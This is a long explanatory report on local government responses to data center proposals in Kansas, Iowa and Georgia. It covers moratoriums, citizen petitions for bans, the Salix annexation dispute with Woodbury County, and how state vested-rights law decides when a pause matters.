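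Rexroad had made the same objection to the permit requirement a month earlier, and the commission went ahead with the requirement anyway. The objection is stronger against a ban. If a vague permit rule covers a biotech company by mistake, the company can apply for a permit and probably get one, but a ban would not give it that option.

Craver thought the city was making the job unnecessarily hard. She said other governments and institutions had already dealt with the legal questions, and Lawrence could use their definitions. She had a point, because residents elsewhere in Kansas had drafted bans that defined a data center by the power it used, and a high enough threshold would exempt almost any biotech company. A power threshold would not settle the limits on noise, water or setbacks, but a city could ban the largest data centers first and write those rules later. Larkin's advice to do everything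 at once is simpler for the city's lawyers and planners, but it makes residents wait longer for a rule they already want.

As of the October vote, the city had not written a definition, a size or power threshold, or any limits on water and electricity use. Finkeldei said the final rules could include bans, "but all of that will come at the end."

Nancy Thellman, a former Douglas County commissioner, asked what city and county officials were telling each other about data centers. Finkeldei had said in July that he wanted the city's rules to be stricter than whatever the county adopted, but in October the county was still relying on its de facto pause. If the city's rules are stricter, developers will have another reason to prefer county land, where the mayor already expected the big projects to go.

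### Forcing a ban by petition

Residents of several other Kansas cities sought bans by petition under K.S.A. 12-3013, a state law that lets voters propose a city ordinance. In cities of the first class, a petition needs signatures equal to 25% of the number of people who voted in the last regular city election. In cities of the second and third classes, it needs 40%, according to the Kansas Legislature's *12-3013. Petition for proposed ordinance* (2023). City elections often draw few voters, so the required number can be small. In Ottawa, in the next county south of Lawrence, it was 658.

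If the petition has enough valid signatures, the city's governing body must pass the ordinance within 20 days or send it to the voters. But the law applies only to ordinances that are mainly *legislative*, which means they set new policy. An *administrative* ordinance mainly directs how the city carries out a policy it already has. Most ordinances do some of both, so a city that dislikes a petition can go to court and argue that the proposed ordinance is administrative.

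The city of Ottawa agreed to sell land to a developer for a possible 300-acre data center, and a group called Ottawa United responded by gathering more than 1,000 signatures on a petition, O'Shea Becker reported in *Demand letter delivered* for the television station KSHB. The petition's proposed ordinance would ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts inside the city limits. The county clerk verified the petition on August 7, but city commissioners took no action, on their lawyers' advice, and the group sued.

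On September 3, Judge Eric Godderz ordered the question onto Ottawa's November ballot without deciding whether the ordinance was legislative. A ballot deadline was one day away, and using the general election would save the city the $10,000 to $15,000 cost of a special election, according to *Judge rules data center question will go on Ottawa's November ballot* (O'Shea Becker, 2026). The residents won the remaining dispute on October 20, the day of Lawrence's permit vote. *Ottawa residents win case against city* (O'Shea Becker, 2026) reported that the ruling gave voters the right to decide on a 10-year ban. Voters approved the ban overwhelmingly in November, according to a KSHB report quoted in *Ottawa, Kansas Against Data Center* (2026), a post on the local blog Tony's Kansas City.

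Techstrong.it, a technology news site, reported that Emporia's commissioners voted unanimously in August to ask a court whether their residents' petition could legally proceed. A judge ordered the petition's question onto the November ballot as well and left the legal dispute for later.

Edgerton, a small city in Johnson County, sued the organizers of its petition. The county certified the signatures on July 20. Three days later, the city council voted 3 to 1 to seek a declaratory judgment, a court ruling on whether the ordinance was eligible for the petition process (Banks, *City Response to Citizen-Led Petition*, 2026). In its August 4 lawsuit against two residents and a nonprofit, the city called their petition "legally and factually deficient" (Johnson County Post, *Edgerton sues residents over petition seeking to block data centers*, 2026). After a judge ruled on the petition in November,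 the city scheduled a spring special election on a 10-year ban (KSHB 41, *Edgerton, Kansas voters to decide on 10-year data center ban*, 2026).

These petitions have taken longer and cost more than a vote by sympathetic city officials. Ottawa's residents raised thousands of dollars for a lawyer and needed two court rulings. But they got a 10-year ban, five times as long as Lawrence's moratorium, with a definition that their city's planners did not have to write. Across ten states that November, 40 of 41 local data center measures ended in restrictions, according to the Kansas Press Association's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026).

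Opponents in Lawrence have relied mainly on letters, signs and public comment, perhaps because their commissioners already agreed with much of what they wanted. Residents could still try a petition if the final rules are weaker than they expect. Lawrence is a city of the first class, so a petition would need the lower share of signatures, 25%.

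## Why could Woodbury County's moratorium not reach the site that prompted it?

Salix had annexed the land two months before the county acted, and an Iowa county can zone only land outside city limits. The supervisors knew this when they voted. Their moratorium covers the rest of rural Woodbury County, but it could stop a data center at Salix only if a judge undid the annexation, which the county challenged in court in August.

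Two of the officials involved share a surname. Kevin Nelson is the mayor of Salix, and Mark Nelson chairs the county's Board of Supervisors.

### Six landowners join a town

*Left in the Dark!*, a column by Tevis about rural Iowa, reports that the Salix council heard about the annexation in March and approved it unanimously in April. The annexation was voluntary, meaning that the six owners of the land agreed to it. It added roughly 900 acres, just northeast of town, and seven residents to Salix.

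People who lived near the site later told the supervisors that nobody had notified them, Iowa Public Radio reported.

About 100 people came to a council meeting in May to ask about the site. It was not on the agenda, but 20 of them spoke during the open forum. The city attorney said the land was still zoned for agriculture and nobody had asked to rezone it. Mayor Kevin Nelson said the council had no answers because it had received no zoning requests and the landowners had not described their plans. Residents were advised to ask the six landowners.

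The mayor's answer may well have been accurate. If so, the council voted for the annexation in April without learning what the owners wanted to do with the land. That looks odd, because the annexation made the town eight times larger, according to Matthew Ung, a county supervisor.

MidAmerican Energy, the utility, told the *Sioux City Journal* that it did not own the land, but that an affiliated company held options (rights to buy later on agreed terms) on it and on other land, according to Tevis. On June 8, MidAmerican wrote to the council that the affiliate, Midwest Capital Group, had acquired the options to transfer the property to a future customer, who would develop it. In the letter, quoted in *900-Acre Data Center Proposed for Salix, Iowa* (Oladimeji, 2026), MidAmerican described its role as finding and securing a site "well-suited for a large electric customer." A company representative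 confirmed the data center plan at a council meeting two days after the letter.

Under this arrangement, the landowners kept their land while the utility looked for a buyer, so the annexation finished before residents had a developer to question about water, noise or building size.

### Eleven days in June

On June 12, Mark Nelson, the county chairman, said the supervisors would take up data centers at their next meeting. According to Hayworth's *Nelson says Woodbury County will take up issue of data centers*, he said the county had no zoning for them at the time. He wanted a slow process with public meetings, and asked whether the county should have a moratorium in the meantime.

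More than 150 people gathered in the Salix city park on the evening of June 15, and most of them opposed the project. Janet Yanak, whose property borders the site, had visited a large data center in the Omaha area and said the sound and vibration there never stopped. Steve King, a former Republican congressman, objected to subsidies and said developers should pay the full cost of their projects.

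In another part of the park, union leaders were handing out information about the benefits. Chad Small, a business representative for the operating engineers' union who grew up in the area, remembered when Salix had two auto body shops and two bars. He said the town no longer had even a gas station.

The supervisors met the next day. Yanak asked them to act even though the county no longer controlled the land beside hers, so that no other project could appear before the county had strong rules. Steve Corey, who helped organize the park gathering, gave the board a petition and complained that the project had been kept from officials and residents. Mark Nelson agreed that the county had been "blindsided." The supervisors supported a one-year moratorium and asked the county attorney to check whether Salix had followed state law.

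Ung thought the process was wrong even if it was legal. "I have a ton of heartburn about this process," he said.

The supervisors formally approved the moratorium 5–0 on June 23. Their resolution gave two main reasons, according to the Woodbury County Board of Supervisors' *Minutes* (2026): the county's table of permitted land uses did not include data centers, and accepting applications during a study could leave the county with projects that its new rules would not have allowed. In a separate vote, the board directed the Zoning Commission to review the permitting procedures and recommend changes.

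Dean Bradham, a member of the plumbers and steamfitters' union, asked the board to reconsider. He said data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, and that the county was too quick to block "any good thing that happens around here," according to Iowa Public Radio's *Woodbury County approves 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). State Senator Kevin Alons, who lives in Salix, supported the pause. He said MidAmerican had evaded his questions about the project's size and scope.

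Everyone involved seems to have understood the limits of the vote. Ung said the vote "isn't about Salix" and could not affect land inside cities. MidAmerican, which says it has helped bring 36 data center projects to its service area since 2007, made the same point through its spokesperson, Geoff Greenwood. Siouxland Public Media (2026) also reported that the supervisors could not halt the Salix project with a county moratorium.

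### How the land left the county's control

The annexation changed which elected officials would decide on a data center:

1. Until the annexation, the site was unincorporated farmland under county zoning. The county code did not list data centers, so a developer would probably have needed the supervisors to change the code, rezone the land, or both.
2. The owners applied to Salix, and the city council accepted the land. The supervisors did not get a vote on this.
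3. Once the city limits moved, county zoning no longer applied. The land kept its agricultural zoning, but the city now had the power to change it.
4. A developer who wants to build there has to persuade the Salix council to rezone the site. Three of the five members are enough.

The decision therefore passed from supervisors who represent a county of more than 100,000 people to the council of a city of about 300. A farmer who lives across the road from the site but outside the new city limits can vote for the supervisors, but not for the council members who will decide what happens on the site.

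An earlier moratorium probably would not have prevented this. The county's resolution stops only applications filed with the county, and an owner who wants to join a city applies to the city. The six landowners could have applied to the city even with the moratorium in force, and other owners next to a town willing to add their land still can.

Corey argued that annexation let the developers avoid the county oversight that wind and solar projects had faced. He was right about the supervisors' vote, but the county had no data center rules to avoid. In Linn County, by contrast, Google turned to annexation by Palo after the county had passed a detailed ordinance.

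Even so, a developer might have had reason to prefer the city. Woodbury County has a restrictive ordinance for commercial wind farms, residents have vocally opposed such farms, and none exist there, according to the Woodbury County Zoning Commission (2026). A company proposing a 900-acre industrial project on farmland could reasonably have expected a difficult hearing from the county.

### What the moratorium can still do

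The moratorium prevents a second surprise, as Yanak asked on June 16. Until June 23, 2027, nobody can apply to build a data center on unincorporated land in the county. This may also affect MidAmerican's affiliate, which told the *Sioux City Journal* that it had options on other land. If any of that land is outside city limits, the affiliate can't apply to build a data center there during the moratorium unless a city annexes it too.

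The moratorium could also cover the original site if the county wins its lawsuit and the court voids the annexation, because the land would presumably return to county zoning. Google had no county approvals that could exempt it, so it would then have to wait for the county's new rules.

Timing could weaken this protection. A ruling after June 2027 would come too late for the current moratorium unless the supervisors had extended it. Salix could also rezone the land while the case was pending. If Google then spent heavily on construction, it might claim a vested right to continue, though a careful company would probably want to know who had authority over the land first.

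### Four more counties

Two counties to the north acted a week before Woodbury County did. On June 16, the supervisors of Plymouth County, which borders Woodbury, approved a one-year moratorium that they can revoke. The vote was 4–0, according to Hayworth (2026) in *More NW Iowa counties joining Woodbury in placing moratoriums on data centers*. Sioux County, just north of Plymouth, recorded its own one-year moratorium in the minutes of a meeting on the same day. Sioux County's moratorium also covers battery energy storage systems, which are large banks of batteries that store power for the grid.

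Ung said that "all three counties are passing moratoriums in response to what one city did." This is plausible given the dates, but Sioux County supervisor Craig Hoftyzer gave broader reasons. In Sioux County Radio's *Sioux County Places One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers, Battery Storage Projects*, he said people were asking about property values, water and electricity, and the county wanted time to write ordinances like the ones it had for wind and solar. He did not rule out data centers, but he doubted they created many jobs and was unsure their property taxes would be worth the resources they used.

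Emmet and Dickinson counties, on the Minnesota border, also adopted moratoriums. In late August, *Growing Trend* (Hayworth, 2026) reported on the spread of the pauses, including Emmet's. Both counties are roughly 100 miles from Salix, so their supervisors were probably reacting more to data centers in general than to the site there.

County moratoriums do not stop towns from approving data centers within their own limits, as became clear in Salix. Towns in Sioux County, for instance, can still do so, and Hoftyzer's forthcoming ordinances will not change that.

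### Salix supports a pause

Only the Salix council could pause development on the annexed land, and opponents asked it to do so on July 8. They brought a petition with 70 signatures, which is a lot for a town of about 300 if most of the signers lived there. More than 100 people attended the meeting, which lasted over two and a half hours.

Council member Gene Monk moved to support a moratorium. "It takes the heat off the whole process," he said, according to Siouxland Public Media. The council voted 3 to 2 to support the concept of a one-year pause, but Mayor Kevin Nelson said it would need another vote in August to take effect.

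Many supporters of a data center worked in construction trades. Some pointed to the economic benefits that data centers had brought to Council Bluffs and the Des Moines area. Others cared mainly about Salix. Leo Jochum described 60 years of businesses closing and said a data center would improve the business climate and lower taxes.

Opponents feared for their rural way of life. Tony Wortmann came from Stanton, Nebraska, to describe living near a large cryptocurrency mine. "Our houses rattled," he said. His warning about noise was serious, but a crypto mine can use quite different buildings and cooling equipment from a Google data center. Yanak's visit to the Omaha area was probably a better comparison, although one visit cannot show how loud a new facility at Salix would be.

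### The Winnebago Tribe and the aquifer

On July 8, Coly Brown, an official of the Winnebago Tribe of Nebraska, told the council that the tribe was four miles from Salix and feared that a large development would harm an important aquifer nearby. An aquifer is a layer of rock, sand or gravel that holds groundwater, which wells draw on. The tribe opposed a data center but wanted the council to consult it government to government, as a sovereign nation rather than as another speaker in the public forum.

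The tribe later passed a resolution against hyperscale data centers on or near its reservation. "Whatever you guys do will affect us," Keely Bassette Purscell, a tribal council member, told the Salix council in August. She invited the audience to a teach-in on AI data centers that the tribe was helping to organize.

Mapleton residents John and Sharon Polifka raised similar worries in a letter that Tevis reprinted. They wrote that two local lakes were nearly dry after years of drought, and they feared that pumping groundwater for a data center would lower the water table and leave people without working wells. They said a typical data center uses 300,000 to 500,000 gallons a day.

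Small, the union representative, had said in June that the project would have plenty of water and would not need to drill into aquifers. Nobody could have known that yet, because MidAmerican had no customer in June, and when Google emerged as the customer, it had not settled how much water it would use. Nobody could have known whether Brown's fear was justified either, since the effect on the aquifer depends on the cooling system and its water source.

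The tribe still had the better case for waiting, because a council can require an aquifer study before it rezones the land but may have much less power to do so afterward.

### Google and the lawsuit

At the July meeting, MidAmerican's Adam Jablonski told the council, "There is no customer, there is no development plan." Less than four weeks later, on August 3, Google announced an agreement with the utility for a data center development in Salix, according to *Google finalizes agreement with MidAmerican Energy for possible data center in Salix* (Perez, 2026).

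The county went to court the next day. Its supervisors had decided unanimously in mid-July to seek judicial review of the annexation. Mark Nelson, the county chairman, said, "We will let a judge decide" (Hayworth, *With possible Woodbury County lawsuit looming, Salix mayor defends annexation process*, 2026).

Salix Mayor Kevin Nelson called the supervisors misguided. He said the city's longtime law firm, Crary Huff, had checked the statutes and court cases from similar cities and advised the city at every step.

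The county made two main claims in its petition to the Iowa District Court, according to Siouxland Public Media's *Data center moratorium?* (2026):

- Salix improperly accepted four individual applications for land that was not adjacent to the city.
- The county did not have enough time to consult with the city, suggest changes or pass a resolution before the annexation.

The county also argued that Salix had failed to notify residents properly, Iowa Public Radio reported.

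The claim about adjacent land may depend on whether the court considers each application separately. Several owners brought their land into the city together, and a field that does not touch the city limits can still be part of a block that does. The city could argue that only the block as a whole has to touch the limits. The county calls the four applications "individual," which suggests it will argue that the land in each one must touch them.

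The timing claim is easier to understand. If the county had a right to comment and did not get a fair chance to do so, the process failed to serve one of its main purposes. But a judge might ask whether the supervisors could have changed the outcome, since all the owners consented and the city council was unanimous. Mark Nelson's complaint that the county was blindsided helps the county politically, but a court will compare the notice Salix gave with the notice the law required.

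The Salix council met in closed session for 45 minutes on August 6 to discuss legal strategy. It was due to vote on the moratorium six days later.

### Salix votes its moratorium down

City officials postponed that meeting after receiving death threats on social media. It took place on August 20 with more than 100 people present, and the council rejected the moratorium 3 to 2. At least one member had changed sides since July.

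The proposal would have imposed a one-year moratorium while the city considered regulations, and the council could have shortened or lengthened it. Monk argued that members needed the year to research the subject and that the town's voters could then decide. "It's too big of a decision for us five people," he said. He also believed that the council had already approved the moratorium in July and only had to settle its terms, but Kevin Nelson's explanation at the July meeting contradicts this. Others were also upset by the result. The mayor called for police officers when people disrupted the meeting, but the officers made no arrests.

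Council member Denise Burkhart voted no because she wanted more information from Google before deciding whether the project suited the town. "It may not be right for us," she said. Google's representative, Trent Fellers, had similarly asked the council to continue the conversation so that the company could learn about the town's needs and earn its trust.

Burkhart's reason is weaker than it sounds, because Salix could still have asked Google about water, power and noise during a year-long moratorium while it wrote its rules. A stronger argument would have been that Google might lose interest and build elsewhere. Dolf Ivener, a Sioux City farmer and business owner, came close to saying this when he told the council that it would not get many such chances to add jobs and tax revenue.

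The moratorium would also have changed less in Salix than in Lawrence, where a developer with industrial land could have built by right. Even with the moratorium rejected, Google cannot build at Salix unless the council rezones the land, and the council can refuse.

Opponents lost the assurance that the council would write rules first. Without a moratorium, three members could rezone the site before the city had decided on noise limits, setbacks or water use, and Salix would then have given up its best bargaining position. The same three could have ended a moratorium early, but they would have had to do so in front of the people who had asked for it.

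Mary Herbst of the Salix Guardian Alliance, which opposes the project, wanted the council to give "city and rural citizens a seat at the table." The vote left rural neighbors with little formal power. They can speak at meetings, but their elected supervisors can't vote on the rezoning.

### The rules the county is writing

The county continued its own study, which does not cover the site that prompted the moratorium. Its Zoning Commission scheduled public sessions in Sloan on August 31, in Moville on September 21 and at the Salix Community Center on November 9, even though the county's rules would not apply inside Salix. At a July planning meeting, Supervisor Kent Carper warned that people in Salix might be sensitive about this and that the county needed to be clear about what the sessions were for.

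Carper also asked about conflicts of interest. Corey, who had helped organize the park gathering and delivered the petition to the supervisors, is one of the five zoning commissioners. He told his colleagues that he had an acreage about two miles from a potential data center area and would remain neutral. Neutrality will be hard to reconcile with his public role in June, and a developer who dislikes the rules may bring that up. But the commission only makes recommendations, and the supervisors have the final vote.

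By August 26, county staff had prepared a preliminary report with an outline of possible rules, but not a draft ordinance. The outline raises these options, among others:

| Subject | Options in the August outline |
|---|---|
| Location | Allow data centers only in general industrial districts, with a conditional use permit; prohibit them on agricultural land |
| Notice | Mail hearing notices to a wider area, such as everyone within a mile |
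| Water | Restrict private wells for cooling; require public water supplies and efficient cooling systems |
| Noise | Set day and night limits, measured at property lines or the nearest homes |
| Closure | Require removal of the buildings and a financial guarantee that covers part of the cost |

*Source: Woodbury County Zoning Commission.*

The location rule would make the biggest difference to a project like the one at Salix. Staff drew on the county's comprehensive plan, which does not discuss data centers but discourages scattered industrial development on farmland. The plan highlights two certified industrial sites south of Sergeant Bluff, of about 117 acres each, which together have about a quarter of the land that Salix annexed. A company looking for 900 acres would probably have to ask the supervisors to rezone farmland, which would go against the general direction of the plan.

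Salix could also find some support in the plan, which directs growth into and beside existing towns, because the site is now inside one. But the planners presumably meant land that a town could already serve with roads and utilities, and extending the city limits to take in 900 acres of farmland does not provide either.

The water rule is relevant to the Winnebago Tribe's objection because it could keep a data center from drilling its own wells. It would offer less protection if the public supply drew on the same aquifer. The rule would not apply to Google's site unless Salix copied it or the county won its lawsuit.

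Public opinion in the county is less one-sided than it appears at the meetings. In a survey for the comprehensive plan, 87% of respondents said preserving farmland should be a priority, but the weakness they cited most often was the lack of jobs outside the cities. They were divided on zoning in general, with 27.7% wanting looser policies, 24.8% wanting stricter ones, and many undecided. The survey had no questions about data centers. Most of the written comments on data centers that staff had received by late August expressed worry, especially about water and electricity, and Hayworth reported substantial opposition at the Moville session in September.

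The supervisors have until the moratorium expires in June 2027 to adopt rules, or they can extend it. After the November session, a little over seven months remained for a draft, hearings and votes.

In late August, the annexation case was still pending and the Salix site still needed rezoning. Opponents kept organizing after the council's vote, and in late September they were preparing to host a stop on a national bus tour against data centers, according to *Salix, Iowa people who oppose data center to host national bus tour* (Hayworth, 2026). If Google applies for a rezoning, opponents will need to change only one council vote, assuming that everyone who voted against the moratorium would also vote for the data center.

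## Why pause before any developer has applied?

A town that waits for an application may have to judge it under the rules it wanted to replace. The seriousness of this risk depends on the state. In Georgia, a developer can lock in the existing rules by filing a proper application. In Kansas and Iowa, filing alone generally does not lock them in, and a pause mainly keeps a developer from getting permits and starting work before the new rules are ready.

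Ken Jarrard, Milton's attorney, was fairly blunt about the purpose in June. A local government might well pause to "stop the potential for a data center to come in," he told the council, according to the City of Milton. The argument for doing this early has four steps:

1. The zoning code does not mention data centers, or it allows them by right.
2. Writing better rules takes months, because staff have to study the subject and the public gets a hearing.
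3. A developer who applies in the meantime may be entitled to a decision under the old code.
4. The council therefore has to stop taking applications before it starts writing.

Few people dispute that old codes have gaps or that new rules take time. The argument for pausing before anyone applies depends mostly on what rights a developer gains by applying, which state law determines.

### An old code in Cobb County

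Cobb County, northwest of Atlanta, has a zoning code from 1972. The code "gives no consideration for this more modern land use," according to an August 2026 county meeting agenda quoted by East Cobb News. The agenda described data centers as most similar to a warehouse or a private utility, both of which the code allows by right in light and heavy industrial districts.

A company with an industrial lot in unincorporated Cobb could therefore have applied for the same permits a warehouse needs, without a vote by the commissioners.

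Nobody had formally proposed a data center in Cobb County when the commissioners extended their pause in August. They had adopted it in February so that the county could update its regulations and see what state lawmakers decided, according to 95.5 WSB's *Cobb County approves temporary ban on new data centers*. By August, staff had briefed the commissioners on the coming ordinances but had given no timetable. This supports the claim that new rules take months, although a pause also removes some of the pressure to finish them.

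A code that omits data centers does not always leave this gap. Cobb's officials classified data centers under a comparable use that happened to need no vote. Planners in Douglas County, Kansas, found no comparable use in their code, and the county based its de facto pause on that omission. A town should probably ask its planners how they would classify a data center before deciding how urgently it needs a moratorium.

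### When a developer can keep the old rules

A developer with a vested right can finish a project under the earlier rules, but states differ on when that right begins. In most states, the developer must get a lawfully issued permit and then build or spend substantially in reliance on it, according to the Iowa Supreme Court's *Worthwhile Wind LLC vs. Worth County Board of Supervisors* (2026). In a minority of states, filing an application that complies with the current rules is enough.

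The argument for the stricter rule is that a developer's plans are speculative until the government has approved something. Some states protect applicants earlier, partly because a modern project needs so many approvals that its owner spends heavily long before getting a building permit. This applies well to data centers, whose developers may spend years arranging land and a grid connection.

Georgia is relatively generous to developers. The Georgia Supreme Court's *Brown et al. v. Carson et al*, a 2022 decision, lists four things on which a landowner can base a vested right:

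- permits that the government has already issued
- the law in force when the owner properly files a permit application
- development plans that officials have approved, formally or informally
- official assurances that a building permit will probably issue

The second item is the most worrying for a town without data center rules, because the developer only has to file properly and needs no cooperation from the government.

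In this case, Howard Carson wanted to build houses on 42 lots of 9,000 square feet each in Forsyth County, which borders Milton's home county. In March 2016 the county's planning director confirmed that the code allowed lots of that size. Carson bought the land and, by his own account, spent more than $83,000 on plans, studies and appraisals. On August 9 the county adopted an emergency moratorium on small lots, which it extended after a hearing on September 1. Carson did not apply for a land disturbance permit until September 7. In October the county changed the code to prohibit such lots.

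Carson lost twice. The state supreme court held that the planning director had only described the current zoning, which is not an assurance that a permit will be issued. In *Carson v. Brown* (2023), the Georgia Court of Appeals then held that the September 1 moratorium was valid and barred the county from accepting the application.

Carson applied about a month before the code changed, so without a moratorium he would probably have had a right to a decision under the old lot sizes. The county had also exempted applications that it received before August 9, so his would have been exempt if he had filed about a month earlier. The county said it paused to change the code without "becoming inundated" with applications, the same fear that Milton's staff had described in their draft for an earlier moratorium.

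A moratorium can also come too late even though nobody has filed. In *Cannon v. Clayton County*, a 1985 Georgia case, the owners had spent money beyond the purchase price, relying on the zoning and on assurances that they could get a permit. The county could not use a later moratorium to defeat their rights. A Georgia council that wants a pause to work should therefore find out what its officials have been telling developers. (In a footnote to the Carson decision, the state supreme court suggested that this rule about assurances may conflict with a Georgia statute on unauthorized promises by officials, but it did not decide the question.)

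A zoning mistake can cause legal problems for decades. Bartow County, Georgia, had no valid zoning ordinance for about two years in the early 1990s. In 2017, the Georgia Supreme Court ruled in *Southern States-Bartow County, Inc. v. Riverwood Farm* that the replacement ordinance's provision on rights acquired during that gap was unconstitutional as applied to one company.

Kansas protects a data center developer much later in the process. Under K.S.A. 12-764 (Kansas Legislature, 2023), the right to a non-residential use vests only after the city or county has issued every required permit, construction has begun, and the developer has completed "substantial amounts of work." The rights expire if the developer has not done that much within 10 years of getting the permits. Rights for housing vest earlier, when the owner records a plat, the official map dividing land into lots.

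The Kansas statute lets a city or county set an earlier vesting date in its own zoning regulations, so a developer in Lawrence would need to check the city's code as well as the statute.

Iowa law also generally protects a developer from later zoning changes only if the developer has a permit or another formal approval and has relied on it. Otherwise, a court applies the zoning law in force when the government makes its decision. The Iowa Supreme Court confirmed this in a wind turbine dispute on April 24, 2026, two months before Woodbury County adopted its moratorium.

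The developer in that case, Worthwhile Wind, had been planning as many as 55 turbines in Worth County since 2018. It had signed agreements with more than 100 landowners and spent about $2.8 million, not counting $3.8 million in deposits for a grid connection. But it had never applied for a permit to build the turbines. Most of the county was unzoned, and no such permit existed. The supervisors adopted a moratorium in April 2021 and new rules in June 2022, and the company sued.

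The Iowa Supreme Court ruled that private spending alone, however large, could not create a vested right. The decision is a problem for companies that prepare sites for someone else. Worthwhile planned to sell its project to another company before construction, much as MidAmerican's affiliate collected land options at Salix for a future customer. Land options, studies and a place in the queue for electricity would not be enough to keep a project under the old rules.

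Justice McDermott, the only dissenter, thought this was unfair. The county had publicly welcomed wind farms and advertised that it required no permits, yet the company lost because it did not have one. "What was Invenergy supposed to do in this situation?" McDermott asked, referring to Worthwhile's parent company. McDermott also cited older Iowa cases in which owners won without a construction permit, including one who had spent only $8,126.

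The objection is good where land is unzoned. It would help a data center developer less in rural Woodbury County, where land is zoned and a company would expect to need permits.

### The same application in three states

Suppose a city council announces on March 1, 2027, that it will write data center rules. Its current code allows data centers by right on industrial land. On March 8, a developer files a complete building permit application for a data center on an industrial parcel, and the project meets every existing standard. On September 13, the council adopts its new rules, which require a larger setback than the parcel can provide.

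The table compares the effects of only making the announcement on March 1 with those of also adopting a valid moratorium that night and keeping it in force until September 13. The table assumes the Kansas city has not chosen an earlier vesting date.

| State | No moratorium | Moratorium from March 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | The old rules apply, and the developer can build | The city does not accept the application; the new rules apply | Georgia Supreme Court; Georgia Court of Appeals |
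| Kansas | The new rules apply, unless the developer has every permit and has done substantial work by September 13 | The city issues no permits, so no right vests; the new rules apply | Kansas Legislature |
| Iowa | The new rules apply, unless the developer has relied on a permit or officials stalled the application in bad faith | The city has no pending application to stall; the new rules apply | Iowa Supreme Court |

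In Georgia, the moratorium reverses the result. Without it, the council's announcement amounts to a warning that developers should file quickly.

In Kansas, a developer would have about six months to get every permit and finish a substantial amount of construction. That would be difficult for a hyperscale campus, so the new rules would probably apply to it even without a moratorium. A company fitting servers into an existing building might finish in time.

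Without a moratorium, Iowa law puts the city's staff in an uncomfortable position. A developer could submit an application that meets the current rules while staff know the council is writing new ones that would block it. If they approve it promptly, the developer can start building and acquire a vested right. If they delay it until September, the developer can accuse them of bad faith, and a court that agreed would apply the old rules.

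Bad faith is hard to prove in Iowa because a developer has to show that officials acted illegally and with an improper purpose. Officials can largely avoid such claims by adopting a moratorium before anyone applies. Worthwhile Wind had not filed anything, so the court said Worth County had "nothing to delay."

An early pause also looks less like an attack on one company. Worth County's moratorium referred to "a wind energy company" that had been acquiring rights from landowners, and the court called this language suggestive. The county survived the company's challenge partly because the real target was the later ordinance, which the supervisors had passed after more than a year of negotiation. Woodbury County was more careful and based its resolution on gaps in the county code, even though everyone at its June meetings knew about Salix.

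These differences make Lawrence's moratorium look less urgent than Milton's. Lawrence began its special use permit amendment on July 14 and adopted it on October 20. If a company had applied on July 15 and the city had no moratorium, state law would have protected the project from the new requirement only if the company had obtained its permits and done substantial work within about three months. The moratorium was useful in preventing a project from escaping the requirement this way, though that was fairly unlikely. Without it, staff would also have had to process the application, and a dispute about the vesting date could have gone to court.

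### The project that Marietta's pause did not cover

Marietta, a city in Cobb County, adopted its moratorium after a developer had applied. On May 19, 2026, the self-storage company Prime Storage asked the city to let it put an 18-megawatt data center in part of a building off Delk Road, beside Interstate 75. The site would keep its commercial zoning, with a data center as an added use.

Marietta city staff wrote that the city had no data center standards and that reviewing the proposed data center under existing commercial categories might not address all its unusual features, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta to hear data center proposal off Delk Road*. The application also lacked technical specifications for the cooling system, even though apartments and a hotel were nearby.

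Seven weeks after the filing, on July 8, the council unanimously adopted a moratorium that did not apply to the Delk Road project. About two hours later it voted 7–0 to postpone its decision on the project until August, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Marietta City Council tables approval of new data center* (2026). Council member Cheryl Richardson wanted to hear from a sound engineer first. John Mendoza, who lives nearby, read out the staff's comments about the missing standards and asked, "So why are we even considering this?" (East Cobb News, *Marietta delays data center request; issues moratorium*).

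In August the council approved the project 5–2. The motion included a list of conditions, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta City Council approves data center off Delk Road*:

- constant monitoring of the site
- an independent sound study
- compliance with the city's existing noise limits
- silencing of the coolers and generators
- a promise not to build data centers at Prime Storage's other Marietta properties

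These restrictions apply to only one company, and the council approved the project before receiving the independent sound study. Richardson, who had complained that the existing study did not cover several backup generators running at once, voted no. Prime Storage's attorney said this had happened only twice in the last couple of years at the data center next door, for a few hours. If the city had written its rules first, it could have required a study of that situation before the vote.

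An earlier moratorium would have given Marietta time to do so, but the council may not have needed one to stop the project. Prime Storage was asking for a rezoning, not a permit that the code already guaranteed. Georgia's rule about applications entitles a developer to a decision under the existing law, which in Marietta left that decision to the council.

Shelia Edwards, a candidate for the state utility commission, made a similar point after the vote. "I just struggle to believe that the Council had zero tools" to delay the project, she said. The council had already delayed it once. Some members may have liked the proposal, which the company described as a small facility for hospitals, emergency services and local businesses, not an AI data center.

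Another Marietta site is a better example of a pause that came too late. The city had already approved land on Bells Ferry Road for a data center, and the Atlanta Community Press Collective reported that the moratorium did not apply there either. The site had no active proposal, because a plan for up to 100 megawatts had fallen through and talks about a smaller project had stalled. But the council had already given up much of its power to refuse a new one.

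### When the council can already say no

If a project needs a rezoning or an annexation, a developer cannot secure approval by filing early. The council can refuse either one, so a moratorium adds much less protection in these cases. Mayor Finkeldei made essentially this argument in Lawrence in April, and it also applies to the annexed farmland at Salix.

Large campuses are the most likely to need such a vote, because few towns have hundreds of empty acres already zoned for industry. A moratorium may therefore have the least effect on the projects that residents fear most. It has more effect on a smaller data center planned for an existing industrial lot.

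Marietta Mayor Steve Tumlin has said the city lacks the electrical capacity for large data centers, including those for AI, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). If he is right, the city's moratorium mostly affects smaller facilities like the one off Delk Road.

The council had also considered replacing its moratorium with a rule limiting new data centers to heavily industrial areas. A narrow amendment like this can fill most of the gap in the zoning rules while staff work on the details. But where data centers are allowed by right, a Georgia city would still need a short moratorium to cover the notice period before the hearing on the amendment.

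A council can lose its veto over a project by zoning the land for industry before it knows who will build there, as Lawrence once did. A moratorium would prevent that mistake only if the council also considered what the new zoning would allow after the pause ended.

Developers can also challenge a refusal in court. A Kansas statute, quoted in the Kansas Supreme Court's *Austin Properties v. City of Shawnee* (2025), gives anyone aggrieved by a city's final zoning decision 30 days to ask a district court whether it was reasonable. A city with written limits on noise or water could point to the one that a project failed to meet. Without such limits, its lawyers would have to defend the refusal on more general grounds, possibly after a meeting where most speakers said only that they did not want a data center.

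A moratorium lets staff spend their time on data center rules instead of rezoning requests. A council that controls every large site could reasonably skip the moratorium and refuse rezonings until its rules were ready, but staff would have to review each request and the council would have to refuse each developer separately.

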